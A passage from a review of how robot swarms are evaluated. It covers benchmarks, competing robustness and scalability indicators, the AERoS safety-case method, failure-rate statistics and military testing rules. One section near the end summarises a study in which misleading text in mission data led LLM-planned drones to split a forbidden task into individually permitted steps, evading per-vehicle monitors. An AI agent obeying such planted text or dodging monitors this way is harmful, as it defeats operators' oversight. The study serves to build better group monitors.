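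Nguyen and colleagues also scored partial progress. No model completed any of the humanoid's tasks, but average progress ranged from 13% to 23%. A similar score could help distinguish between swarm controllers that all fail a hard mission.

### Why shared tests are harder for swarms

The effort each trial takes is one obstacle. One person ran about 150 trials with Spot in three days, but a trial with ten drones needs all ten to be charged and working at once. If each drone independently has a 95% chance of being ready, the chance that all ten are ready is only about 60%.

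Airspace rules add to the difficulty. Kegeleirs and Birattari note that drone swarms typically need exemptions from aviation rules, and that the requirements vary by country. To get permission at one site, a team might have to fly its drones lower or farther apart than at another, which would change the task.

Weather is harder still to standardise, because nobody can rebuild a gust from a seed. The analysis by Gläßer and colleagues helps to show what this costs. If a team tests K layouts and makes J attempts at each, the variance of its average score is:

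variance = (S + B/J) / K

S is the variance in scores between layouts, and B is the variance due to chance within a layout. More attempts at the same layout reduce only B's contribution to the variance of the average score. For an outdoor swarm, each day's weather counts as a layout. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points from day to day and another 10 from flight to flight, so S and B are both 100. The average of twenty flights then has a standard deviation of 7.4 points if they are spread over two days, and 3.9 if they are spread over ten. Verdoucq's team flew on two consecutive windy days, so more flights on those days would have added little information about performance in other weather.

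Comparing two robots' scores on the same layouts largely cancels out differences in difficulty. A drone team could approximate this by alternating flights of two controllers on the same day, much as Nguyen's operators ran two models in turn. The wind may change between flights, so the team would also need to record it for each one.

Swarm researchers would also have to agree on a task. Opening a drawer by 10 centimetres is the same task for the robots Spot and Stretch, but "foraging" can mean carrying a box or driving over a black patch. A common task would have to fix the number of robots, the size of the area, the time limit and what each robot may know about its position. These choices can affect which method performs best. Kegeleirs and Birattari describe a random walk that worked well on the tiny, very simple Kilobots but poorly on e-pucks.

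It would probably be easiest to start indoors with wheeled robots, where airspace and weather don't matter. A seed could set the positions of the walls, the nest and the objects so that several laboratories could build the same arena. The benchmark would need to include picking up and carrying real objects, since the lack of this is one of the main weaknesses of current foraging experiments.

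## Proposed general measures of swarm quality

Teams whose swarms do different tasks could still compare them on general qualities, such as how well a swarm copes with broken robots or a change in its size. Order parameters such as polarisation are of little help because they describe how a group moves, not how well it does its task. Several researchers have instead proposed formulas based on the task score, but they disagree about what the qualities are.

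### Conflicting definitions

Harwell and Gini (2020), in *Improved Swarm Engineering*, limit "robustness" to disturbances inside the swarm, such as sensor noise, broken robots, and robots that join or leave, and put wind and other changes in the surroundings under "flexibility". Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) point out in *Swarm Performance Indicators* that Şahin (2005) and Dorigo and colleagues (2021) include environmental disturbances in robustness. Drones that keep formation in a strong wind therefore show robustness by Şahin's definition but flexibility by Harwell and Gini's.

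Recent experiments show the same split. *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms* (2024) tests "robustness" by moving a swarm to arenas with different layouts, a test that Harwell and Gini's definition rules out. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the word to mean coping with faults and noise, and tests it partly by removing simulated robots from a formation. Both tests are reasonable, but their results can't be compared.

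Definitions of "adaptability" also differ. Harwell and Gini (2019), in *Swarm Engineering Through Quantitative Measurement of Swarm Robotic Principles*, count a swarm as adaptable if it limits its losses in bad conditions and takes advantage of good ones. In their 2020 paper, an adaptable swarm performs the same in all conditions, so an improvement counts against it. Milner and colleagues treat any improvement as very good adaptability. A swarm that delivers more when the wind drops would therefore score well on Milner and colleagues' measure but badly on Harwell and Gini's 2020 measure.

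For scalability, Kuckling (2023) requires that adding or removing robots does not significantly affect performance. Hamann and Reina (2022) require performance to rise with swarm size, and Hecker and Moses (2015), in *Beyond pheromones*, look at the score per robot. In a simulation by Milner and colleagues, 20 robots delivered 29 items and 40 robots delivered 45. On a strict reading, this swarm fails Kuckling's definition but meets Hamann and Reina's, and its score per robot falls by 22%.

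### Four indicators in a simulated warehouse

Milner and colleagues propose a formula for each of four qualities and test the formulas in a simulated warehouse. The robots, modelled on those of the DOTS testbed in Bristol, randomly search a 10-by-10-metre storage space for items that users request one after another. A robot that has just visited the delivery area tells its neighbours how many seconds ago it was there. A robot carrying the requested item heads for the neighbour with the most recent visit, so no robot needs a map. The task score is the number of items delivered in 500 seconds.

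Scalability compares the growth in the score with the growth of the swarm:

S = (relative change in score) / (relative change in number of robots)

A swarm counts as scalable if S is above 0, and as "superlinearly" scalable if S is above 1, which means that the score grows faster than the swarm. From 30 to 40 robots, the score rises by 36% and the number of robots by 33%, so S is 1.09. The other steps follow from the scores in the same way:

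| Robots | Items delivered | S |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 9 to 18 | 1.00 |
| 10 to 20 | 18 to 29 | 0.61 |
| 20 to 30 | 29 to 33 | 0.28 |
| 30 to 40 | 33 to 45 | 1.09 |
| 40 to 50 | 45 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 50 to 60 | 56 to 65 | 0.80 |
| 60 to 100 | 65 to 74 | 0.21 |
| 100 to 150 | 74 to 69 | −0.14 |

The storage space stays the same size throughout, so S includes the effect of crowding. Beyond 100 robots, crowding outweighs the extra help.

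Two further indicators deal with broken robots. Fault tolerance (FT) shows whether a broken robot harms the swarm more by staying than by being removed. A robot whose wheels have failed is an obstacle, but it may still pass on useful information. The test therefore needs three scores: one for the healthy swarm, one with the broken robots left in place, and one with the same number of robots removed.

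FT = (score with broken robots in place − score with them removed) / score of healthy swarm

Robustness (R) allows the swarm to lose only the broken robots' share of the work:

R = relative change in score + share of robots that failed

Values above 0 count as fault tolerant and robust. With 25 healthy robots, the swarm delivered 39 items, and with 23 it delivered 35. Milner and colleagues then gave two of the 25 robots one fault at a time:

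| Fault in two robots | Items delivered | FT | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always signal that they are in the delivery area | 38 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| They cannot pick up items | 41 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| They cannot communicate | 41 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| They cannot deliver items | 15 | −0.51 | −0.54 |

The last fault is so damaging because the swarm must deliver items in the order they were requested. If a faulty robot is holding the next item, every later delivery has to wait. The average over the four faults would be about 34 items, which looks harmless, so testing each fault separately is one of the proposal's strengths.

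R and FT differ only in the baseline they use for the remaining healthy robots. R uses a proportional estimate, in which 23 robots do 23/25 of the work of 25, or 35.9 items. FT uses the score measured with 23 healthy robots, which is 35. The two measures give similar results here, but they can differ widely when the robots are crowded. Suppose that 50 of 150 robots break down and the swarm's score drops from 69 to 50 items. R is then +0.06, so the swarm counts as robust. But 100 healthy robots deliver 74 items without the broken ones in the way, so FT is −0.35. FT requires an extra test but is the better guide to whether someone should remove the broken robots.

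The threshold for calling a swarm robust under R is also a choice, which Milner and colleagues present as a reasonable suggestion. In *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024), real microrobots turned a rod together while some of their actions were random. When half were random, the swarm kept 30% of its original performance, and the paper describes it as still functional. If half the actions count as half the robots, R is −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, so the swarm is not robust by this measure.

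### Adaptability and the size of the change

Adaptability compares the change in the score with the change in some condition, such as the number of obstacles:

A = 1 + (relative change in score) / |relative change in the condition|

A swarm counts as adaptable if A is above 0. When the number of items in the warehouse rose by 17%, from 60 to 70, the score fell by 30%, from 44 to 31. This gives A = −0.77, so the swarm was not adaptable to the number of items. Milner and colleagues note that 31 items may still be enough for the user, because A measures the swarm's sensitivity to change rather than its performance.

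A different test shows a weakness in the formula. As the warehouse width increased from 0.5 to 2 metres, the score fell from 47 items to 8, a loss of 83%. The width grew by 300%, so A is 0.72, and Milner and colleagues call the swarm adaptable to this change. Even a swarm that delivered nothing at 2 metres would have had an A of 0.67. A score cannot fall by more than 100%, so a swarm passes automatically whenever the condition more than doubles, and a developer could turn a failure into a success by testing a more extreme condition.

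The result also depends on where a scale has its zero. Suppose that a swarm's score drops by a quarter when the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius. The temperature has doubled in Celsius, so A is 0.75. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 50 to 68 degrees, or 36%, and A is 0.31. In kelvin, it is only 3.5%, and A is about −6. Lengths and numbers of items have a natural zero and avoid this problem, but A cannot be calculated if a test starts at zero. This affects tests of wind and radio delay, which are among the conditions that matter most outdoors. A developer who wants to compare calm air with a wind of 5 metres per second, or no delay with a delay of half a second, has to divide by zero.

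A table of scores at several wind speeds would avoid all these problems and also show where the swarm stops working, which a single A does not.

### Differences of one or two items

With one robot falsely signalling that it was in the delivery area, the swarm delivered 41 items instead of 39. A robot that misleads its neighbours is unlikely to help them, so the increase is more likely to be ordinary variation between runs. Milner and colleagues do not report how many runs each score is based on or how much the results varied between runs.

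Other scores support this. In the fault tests, the healthy swarm of 25 robots delivered 39 items. Removing one robot left the score at 39, removing a second lowered it to 35, and removing a third raised it to 36. In the scalability test, 30 robots delivered only 33 items. The settings may have differed between the tests, although the paper mentions no difference.

By a rough calculation, a score of 39 would have a standard deviation of about 6 items if deliveries happened independently at random moments. Real deliveries are probably more regular, because each one takes time, but even with half that variation, chance could explain most of the differences between the faults. Only the drops to 15 items, and to 12 with three robots unable to deliver, are clearly larger than this variation.

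A small difference in results can therefore change whether a swarm counts as robust. With three robots sending false signals, the swarm delivered 35 items, and R was 0.02. If it had delivered one item fewer, R would have been negative and the swarm would no longer have counted as robust.

The S of 1.09 is no more reliable, because it depends on the low score for 30 robots. If they had delivered 37 items, halfway between the scores for 20 and 40 robots, S would have been 0.65. Milner and colleagues suggest that someone with 30 robots could use this S to decide whether to buy ten more, but buying them on the basis of a single unexplained dip would be risky.

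More runs would settle most of these doubts and take little effort in simulation. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) varied the size of a simulated swarm from 5 to 250 robots in steps of 5, with 30 trials at each size. Errors in movement grew slowly at first and more steeply beyond about 100 robots. These 1,500 trials are much better evidence of a trend than one score per size would be.

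### Combined faults and recovery

Each indicator covers one fault or condition at a time. Milner and colleagues see this as an advantage, because researchers must then say "adaptable to changing warehouse width" rather than just "adaptable". But disturbances interact, as noise and delay did in Virágh's simulations, so a developer cannot simply add up the results of separate tests.

The indicators also leave out how long a swarm takes to recover. Winfield and Bjerknes had already proposed measuring self-repair time in 2013, the time working robots need to get away from failed ones that hold them back. A swarm that stops for 200 seconds and then catches up can have the same total as one that slows down slightly throughout. The difference may not matter in a warehouse, but it could be decisive for drones that have to keep their distance.

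The timing of a fault also matters. In *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated robots arranged themselves in a regular grid. When some of them froze after the grid had formed, the measures of order did not change. This is unsurprising because a robot in a finished grid has no need to move, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of robots freezing while the grid is forming.

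### Ratios and the reality gap

All four indicators (S, FT, R and A) use relative changes, so they are still correct if a simulator overestimates every score by the same factor, because that factor cancels out. Experiments are needed to test whether simulators do err by a constant factor.

Hecker and Moses provide some evidence by calculating their own measures both in simulation and on real robots. Up to six small wheeled robots, called iAnts, searched 100 square metres of indoor floor for 256 printed tags. Each setting had five real runs and 100 simulated ones, and each run lasted an hour. The robots remembered good places and shared them through a central server, so the group was not fully decentralised.

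Their scalability is the score per robot in a group, as a percentage of the score of one robot working alone:

| Robots | Scalability in simulation | Scalability on real robots | Simulated score / real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 89% | 68% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 79% | 56% | 1.6 |

The simulation was nearly accurate for one robot, but its error grew with the size of the group. Because the error was not a constant factor, it does not cancel in Milner's S. For going from one robot to six, S is 0.75 in simulation and 0.47 on real robots. Hecker and Moses suspect that the real robots got in each other's way, since their simulation did not include collisions. In their largest simulation, of 768 robots, scalability was 27%. If the error keeps growing with the size of the group, the real figure would be lower.

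Flexibility, by contrast, was higher on the real robots than in simulation. Hecker and Moses measure it by testing a strategy on an arrangement of tags it was not designed for, then expressing its score as a percentage of the score of the strategy designed for that arrangement. A strategy designed for a mixture of large and small clusters reached 82% in simulation and 93% on the real robots when all the tags were in large clusters, and 86% and 96% when they were scattered at random. With only five real runs per setting, some of this difference may be due to chance. Still, a developer could not have corrected both measures by assuming that the simulator always overestimated performance.

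Their third measure, error tolerance, is the percentage by which a strategy improves if the developer designs it in a simulation with sensor errors instead of an error-free one. For clustered tags, it was 14% both in simulation and on the robots, which shows that modelling errors during design helps. The name is misleading because the measure does not show how much the errors reduce the swarm's performance. In simulation, they lowered the average score of strategies evolved for clustered tags by 42%.

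### Performance lost to interference

Harwell and Gini try to measure both how much a score changes and why. They simulated four controllers for collecting objects, from a simple random walk to one in which robots divide the work and set up temporary stores. The settings were two warehouses and an outdoor search for moving targets, and each experiment had 192 runs of 10,000 seconds each.

Their basic quantity is the performance that a swarm loses because robots have to avoid each other. Applied to the totals for a whole run, it works roughly like this:

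loss = score × share of time that robots spend avoiding each other

Suppose that ten robots collect 20 items and spend 10% of their time on avoidance, a loss of 2 items. Twenty robots collect 32 items and spend 15% of their time on it, a loss of 4.8. If interference had grown in step with the swarm, the loss would have been 4. Harwell and Gini subtract the actual loss from this figure, which gives −0.8. A negative result means that interference is growing faster than the swarm, and a positive one is what they call spatial self-organisation. (They also subtract what independent robots would lose, for example to walls, but this cancels out when both groups have more than one robot.)

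This gives information about causes, which Milner's S does not. S would show that the second ten robots brought in only 12 items, but not whether they were blocking each other or running out of things to collect. Someone who knows the problem is crowding can widen the aisles.

However, the formula can give badly wrong results when a swarm jams. If the twenty robots spend 90% of their time avoiding each other and collect only 2 items, the loss is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The result is then +2.2, which makes the jammed swarm look better organised than the working one. This happens because the formula multiplies the share of time lost by a score that jamming has already reduced. Multiplying the score by the ratio of lost time to useful time would give a loss of 18 items and avoid the problem.

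Harwell and Gini's 2020 formula for scalability also appears to be misprinted. It adapts the Karp–Flatt metric, which computer engineers use to estimate how much of a program cannot run in parallel. The original metric and Harwell and Gini's 2019 formula both use one divided by the speed-up, but the 2020 formula, as printed, uses the speed-up itself. If twice as many robots do twice the work, the result at each time step should be 1. The printed formula gives −2, which is lower than the 0 it gives a swarm that gains nothing from the extra robots, even though Harwell and Gini say that higher values are better. Their code is public and would be safer to copy than the equation.

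### Distances between curves

Harwell and Gini measure flexibility and robustness to noise by comparing whole curves of performance over time. They run the swarm once in ideal conditions and once with a disturbance, then calculate the distance between the two curves, where a smaller distance is better.

Suppose an undisturbed swarm delivers 8 items in each of five successive periods, while a disturbed swarm delivers 8, 4, 12, 8 and 8. Both deliver 40 items, so Milner's indicators don't change. The distance between the curves is 8 items, 4 from the slowdown and 4 from the catching up. Comparing the curves can therefore show a problem that isn't visible in the totals, but the distance alone doesn't show when the swarm recovered. A swarm that delivered one item too few in each of eight periods would also have a distance of 8.

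The calculation uses dynamic time warping, which can match a point on one curve with a slightly earlier or later point on the other. Harwell and Gini want this tolerance because no real swarm can respond instantly. They also use the method to measure "reactivity", meaning how quickly and proportionally performance follows a change in conditions. But if the ideal curve is 8, 8, 4, 4, 8, 8 and the swarm follows one period late with 8, 8, 8, 4, 4, 8, the warped distance is 0, which is a perfect reactivity result despite the delay. Limiting how far the calculation can shift points would reduce this problem, but Harwell and Gini do not mention a limit.

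In the simulated warehouses, the method revealed a threshold at a noise standard deviation of about 0.017 for the sensors and motors, where the behaviour of all four controllers began to change. The change was sharpest in two controllers, one that relied on remembered positions and one that relied on fixed stores. Knowing this threshold helps a developer decide how good the sensors must be.

The reference curve is the main obstacle to using the method on real robots, because it requires a run with noise-free sensors, which is possible only in a simulator. A team could use its calmest, best-calibrated run as the reference, but then the result would depend on how good that run was.

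Harwell and Gini make several other assumptions that suit simulation better than the real world. They describe the environment by a single number that changes over time, and assume that noise affects all sensors equally everywhere. They use queueing theory to model robots that break down or leave, assuming that these events are independent and occur at constant rates. The light show in Melbourne fits neither assumption, since one rise in the wind brought down most of the fleet within minutes.

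It is also unclear whether the measures are right. Harwell and Gini wrote down what they expected of each controller and found that the results largely agreed. They describe this as weak inductive support within object collection, which is fair, because a measure that confirms its designers' expectations may add little to them. A harder test would be to choose a controller by these measures in one setting and see whether it outperforms the others in a new one. In the outdoor search, more self-organisation went with lower performance, so choosing the most self-organised swarm would have been a mistake.

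### Whole curves and the cost of robots

Some researchers doubt that a single number can describe scalability at all. Hamann, Aust and Reina, in *Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms*, recommend plotting the score against the number of robots over the full range of sizes, with the task and the area held constant. For most swarms, they expect the curve to rise to a peak and then fall. One formula for this shape is:

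P(N) = a · Nᵇ · exp(cN)

Here N is the number of robots, a and b are positive, and c is negative. The term Nᵇ stands for the benefit of working together and exp(cN) for interference. The peak is at N = −b/c.

*Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) fits a related formula, the universal scalability law from computing, to results from simulated robots that judge the pattern on a floor. Their accuracy rose up to about 10 to 15 robots and then slowly declined. A fitted curve uses all the scores, so one odd result, like the 33 items for 30 robots in Milner's warehouse, affects it less than it affects S.

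Hamann and colleagues also recommend subtracting the cost of the robots from the score. In Milner's warehouse, 100 robots delivered the most items. But if each robot's cost were counted as half a delivered item, 60 robots would have the highest net score of the sizes tested, at 35 compared with 24 for 100 robots.

Cost can change the choice of controller too. Harwell and Gini (2019) chose a random walk with about 8,192 simulated robots over a controller that did almost as well with 2,048, because the random walk was more reactive and adaptable. Their measures do not include the price of the roughly 6,000 extra robots.

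Even a full curve depends on the choice of task score, and Hamann and colleagues think nobody is likely to settle that choice in a general way. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) reports three scores for groups of two and four simulated robots exploring an area. With four robots instead of two, the number of sectors explored rose from 18.24 to 22.53, the distance travelled from 91 to 186 metres, and the reward used in training from 2,977 to 6,134. Milner's S is 0.24 for sectors, 1.04 for distance and 1.06 for reward, so the same swarm is superlinearly scalable by distance or reward but far from it by sectors.

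### Why neither set became a standard

Milner (2024) presented the four indicators again in a doctoral thesis, *Swarm performance indicators and algorithms for logistics use cases*, together with a decision-making algorithm for robot swarms. No published study appears to apply either Milner's indicators or Harwell and Gini's measures to real robots.

The amount of robot time needed is one likely reason. Milner's fault tests involve 16 combinations of fault and swarm size. Ten runs of each would take 22 hours with up to 25 robots, not counting the time to charge them and reset the warehouse. The results would hold for only one task and four faults. For Harwell and Gini's measures, 192 runs of 10,000 seconds would take 22 days of continuous operation per experiment. A useful average would need fewer runs, but even a tenth as many would be a lot for most laboratories.

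A team that does this work also gains little if others do not do the same. An S of 0.6 means little unless another swarm has been through a similar test, with the same area, range of sizes and task score. Teams therefore tend to design measures for their own purposes. Jin and colleagues, for example, have a general measure of how consistent a swarm is with their fluid model, and add separate measures for deliveries, formation and communication links. The general measure can be calculated for any task, but it shows how well the swarm fits the model rather than how well it works.

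The conflicting definitions make this harder, because a team that wants to report "robustness" must first choose a definition. It could avoid the choice by publishing the score of every run, together with the number of robots, the fault and the conditions. Readers could then calculate S, R or a fitted curve, and see whether a difference of two items was larger than the usual variation between runs. Milner's group is well placed to try this, because the robots in its simulated warehouse are modelled on real ones in Bristol.

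## How much testing a safety claim needs

A swarm with a high task score may still be too dangerous to use near people. Whoever approves it has to judge the evidence for a claim about a particular harm, for example that fifty robots in a certain building will have fewer than one hard collision a day. Safety engineers call the structured argument linking the evidence to the claim a safety case. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *AERoS* how to build one for a swarm. They adapted University of York guidance on machine learning because existing robot safety standards deal with individual robots and do not cover hazards from emergent behaviour.

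### The six stages of AERoS

The example throughout is a swarm that runs the cloakroom at public events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. The robots collect jackets in small boxes, store them and bring them back, and they share the floor with the public.

In the first stage, the developers describe the swarm, the site and the hazards, such as robots blocking an important passage. They also trace how a fault in one robot could spread through its neighbours until it endangers people or stops the whole group.

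In the second stage, they turn the hazards into requirements that somebody can measure. They do this for normal operation, for operation with an acceptable level of faults, and for the worst case. These are some of the requirements for the cloakroom:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hard collisions (above 0.5 metres per second) | Fewer than one in a day without faults, fewer than two in a day with faults |
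| Robots standing still outside the delivery area | Fewer than 10% of the swarm at any time |
| Speed near visitors | Below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres |
| Close encounters (within 2 metres of a person) | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 seconds for the whole swarm, without faults |
| Site | Dry, smooth floor with a slope of 0 to 20 degrees and up to four boxes and robots per square metre |

A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in a simulated copy of its 4-by-4-metre laboratory.

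The third stage defines which tests will count as evidence. All simulations must include slopes between 0 and 20 degrees, and the team must repeat them with robots that have lost all communication. Each test environment must get the same number of runs. A box counts as delivered only if all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it.

The developers then write the controller, by hand or with a search algorithm, and test how well it does the job. In the fifth stage, they check it against each safety requirement, using a method that suits that requirement. A faulty wheel is easier to test on a robot or in simulation than to describe in equations, but a mathematical model may be better for working out how long robots stand still.

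In the last stage, installation, the developers log the differences they expect between the tests and everyday use, then test the swarm again in realistic surroundings where they can shut down every robot at once. At each of the six stages, they also write down how the evidence supports their claims, and these arguments together form the safety case.

### Thresholds and environments left to the user

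Abeywickrama and colleagues offer their numbers as examples, so another team would have to choose its own. They based the thresholds partly on what the robots could realistically achieve, which may differ from what visitors would accept.

Some of the thresholds would be almost impossible to test. One requirement allows hard collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. If the healthy swarm averages one hard collision every two days, that means less than one extra collision in about 2,000 days, which nobody could detect by counting collisions. A limit on the total, such as fewer than two hard collisions a day when robots have faults, is much easier to check.

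The choice of environments is just as open. A team could meet the rule on slopes by testing at 0, 1 and 20 degrees and still miss a problem at 10, much as tests at only the lowest and highest alignment gains would have missed the error in Verdoucq's simulator. The size of the environment also matters. If 10,000 visitors each left a jacket in a box on the floor, they would need at least 2,500 square metres under the limit of four objects per square metre, more than 150 times the area of the laboratory.

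Giving every environment the same number of runs prevents a team from hiding a weakness behind many easy tests, but it can distort the average failure rate. Suppose a swarm never fails on level floors and fails in 10% of runs on steep ones. Equal testing gives a failure rate of 5%, but the rate would be 0.1% in a building where only 1% of the work is on steep floors. The team should therefore report the results for each environment separately so that users can weight them for their own building.

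AERoS also requires enough repeats for the results to represent typical use, but does not specify how many. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave a complete worked example to future work, so it is not yet clear how convincing a finished safety case would be.

### Trials without a failure

Statistics can help with the number of repeats. If a swarm fails in a share p of trials, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can look for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

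p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper bound on a swarm's failure rate is the rate above which the swarm would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all its tests without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When the number of trials, n, is above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A single successful demonstration rules out only very high failure rates. Even a swarm that fails one time in five would succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

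Even a failure rate of 1% may be too high. A swarm with that rate has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 uses. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure causes, since a robot dropping a jacket matters less than a drone falling into a crowd.

To show that the failure rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if one fails. If the team repairs the fault behind a failure, the earlier trials tested a different controller, so it has to start the count again unless it has good reason to think the repair affects nothing else.

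For harms that can happen at any moment, testers count hours or days of operation instead of trials. If hard collisions occur independently and at a constant rate, a swarm that averages three a day still has a 5% chance of a day without any. By the same calculation, three days in the cloakroom without a hard collision would show with 95% confidence that the average is below one a day, but a single such day would not.

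### Ten drones in one flight

A team that flies ten drones thirty times without an accident might count 300 trials and claim a failure rate below 1%. But the drones in a flight share the same wind, software and radio channel, and they respond to each other, so their failures can be closely linked. A single rise in the wind, for example, caused the loss of most of the Melbourne light-show fleet. If whatever brings down one drone tends to bring down all ten, the team has only 30 independent trials and can only claim a failure rate below 9.5%.

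If failures are only partly linked, a flight of N drones counts as more than one independent trial but fewer than N. A standard formula for grouped data divides N by 1 + (N − 1)r, where r is the correlation between failures on the same flight. With r = 0.2, ten drones count as about 3.6 trials. But r is hard to estimate when failures are rare. For a claim about the whole group, such as "no two drones will collide", a flight is one trial however many drones take part.

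Separate flights can be linked as well, for instance by the weather on a single afternoon.

### Conditions outside the sample

The bound on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Three hundred clean runs on a level floor give no bound for a 15-degree slope. If a team divides 300 clean runs equally among ten environments, each gets 30, and the bound for any one environment is 9.5%.

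The number of test runs needed grows quickly when conditions can combine. Five slopes, five densities of boxes and three states of the swarm (healthy, without communication, with faulty motors) make 75 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each combination would take 22,425 runs in total. At 1,000 seconds a run, this is about 260 days of continuous operation.

A simulator could do this in a reasonable time, but the bound would then apply only to the simulated swarm. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reports that realistic test conditions "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes", and calls for checking simulations against live data. A developer could use the simulator to find the most dangerous combinations and use the limited robot time to test those. If the simulation leaves out a hazard, though, it will also lead the developer to choose the wrong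 tests, so some real trials should use conditions picked at random.

Reviewers also need to know where a simulated result came from. Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, point out that a result nobody can trace back to its inputs may reflect the test set-up instead of the robot. They extended a testing system to automatically record which files, settings and tools produced each result. They demonstrated it with a single simulated robot, but such records matter more for a swarm, where the number of robots and their starting positions can change the outcome.

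### Robots that fail only partly

The choice of faults can matter as much as the number of trials. The classic challenges to the assumption that spare robots make a swarm fault-tolerant are Winfield and Nembrini's *Safety in numbers* (2006) and a later study by Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in which partly failed robots held back the others.

A swarm can often cope better with a robot that has failed completely than with one that has partly failed. Suppose a group has to travel together and one robot's motors fail while it keeps sending signals. Its neighbours still treat it as a member of the group, so the rule that keeps the group together holds them near a robot that can't move. If the robot had lost all power, they could have left it behind.

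Adding robots can make a swarm less reliable when a fault in one robot can hold up the group. If each robot has a 1% chance of such a fault per mission, the chance of at least one is about 10% with ten robots and 63% with a hundred.

Removing a few robots from a running swarm, as Duarte's team did with its boats, is a mild test. AERoS and the fault-tolerance formula of Milner and colleagues are stricter because both require tests with the faulty robots still in place. In one AERoS example, half the robots have motor faults affecting half their wheels. Neither approach can cover every partial fault, so a safety case should state which ones the team tested.

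### Monitoring during operation

No test programme covers everything, so developers can also check the swarm while it works. *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a paper from the US National Security Agency, argues that repeatable tests are no longer workable for groups of learning machines, because nobody can recreate the same noise, weather and timing. It proposes that every machine keep a shared, time-ordered record of messages, positions and internal states, which people could analyse during or after a mission.

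Such records would be valuable, but the argument against conventional testing is overstated. The failure-rate bound requires trials to be independent and to represent the conditions of use, but not to be identical. Some variation in the weather makes them more representative.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for rules that apply to a whole group of surveillance vehicles. One rule limits the group's total radio emissions. The group can exceed this limit even when each vehicle stays below its own, so a monitor that tracks only one vehicle can't detect the violation. Other rules cover how many vehicles may be in a zone at once, whether somebody authorised an entry, and what information the vehicles may collect between them.

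In the main experiment, three simulated drones and a ground vehicle used language models to plan their work. Misleading text in their mission data led them to share out a forbidden task in steps that were each permitted. The group broke three rules. The researchers then repeated the mission with one report lost, and again with one vehicle's radio jammed:

| Monitor | No fault | One report lost | One vehicle jammed |
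|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor on each vehicle | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Group monitor with ordinary messaging | 3 of 3 | 2, with 1 missed | 1, with 2 missed |
| Group monitor that tracks missing reports | 3 of 3 | 2, with 1 "unknown" | 1, with 2 "unknown" |

The last monitor numbers the reports, so a gap in the numbering shows that one is missing. It also has its own clock to detect when a vehicle has gone silent. It did not recover the lost information, but it never cleared a mission without enough evidence. In 500 randomised missions with a lost report, it wrongly cleared none, while the ordinary group monitor wrongly cleared all of them.

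The monitor's rules require it to output "unknown" whenever it detects a gap, so these results mainly confirm that the software follows its rules. The team also reports no flights with real vehicles. It used real messaging software and a flight simulator with four simulated copters.

The design can check only the rules that somebody has written down, and it largely depends on the vehicles reporting truthfully. It also needs a central point to receive reports from the whole group, which a swarm would not otherwise need. Its clock ticks once a second, and in that time two drones flying toward each other at 4 metres per second each can close a gap of 8 metres. Kekatos and colleagues leave collision avoidance to each vehicle's own controller.

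An "unknown" result helps only if the operator has decided beforehand how to respond. Stopping every vehicle may be right in a cloakroom but dangerous in the air. The response also needs its own trials, because it is part of the swarm's behaviour.

Monitoring can also add to the statistical evidence. Every day of normal use is another observation under real conditions, as long as the operator records the days without failures as well as the failures and does not change the controller in between.

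### Official rules for armed systems

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains the main US rules on testing autonomous weapons. It requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic testing, including under operational conditions. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limited. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for input.

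Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security noted that the earlier version of the policy required tests to "ensure" these things, and he called the new wording a softer requirement (Scharre, 2023). The new wording is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a failure will never happen. Ten clean flights and 300 clean flights both give some confidence, but the policy itself does not state which would be "sufficient." It makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

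The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This list does not include the number of vehicles, although changing that number alone can alter a swarm's behaviour, as it did in Verdoucq's simulations. A larger swarm might still need more testing under a separate duty to monitor changes in a system's design. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, including those in surveillance swarms.

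It is also not always clear who has to follow the rules. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

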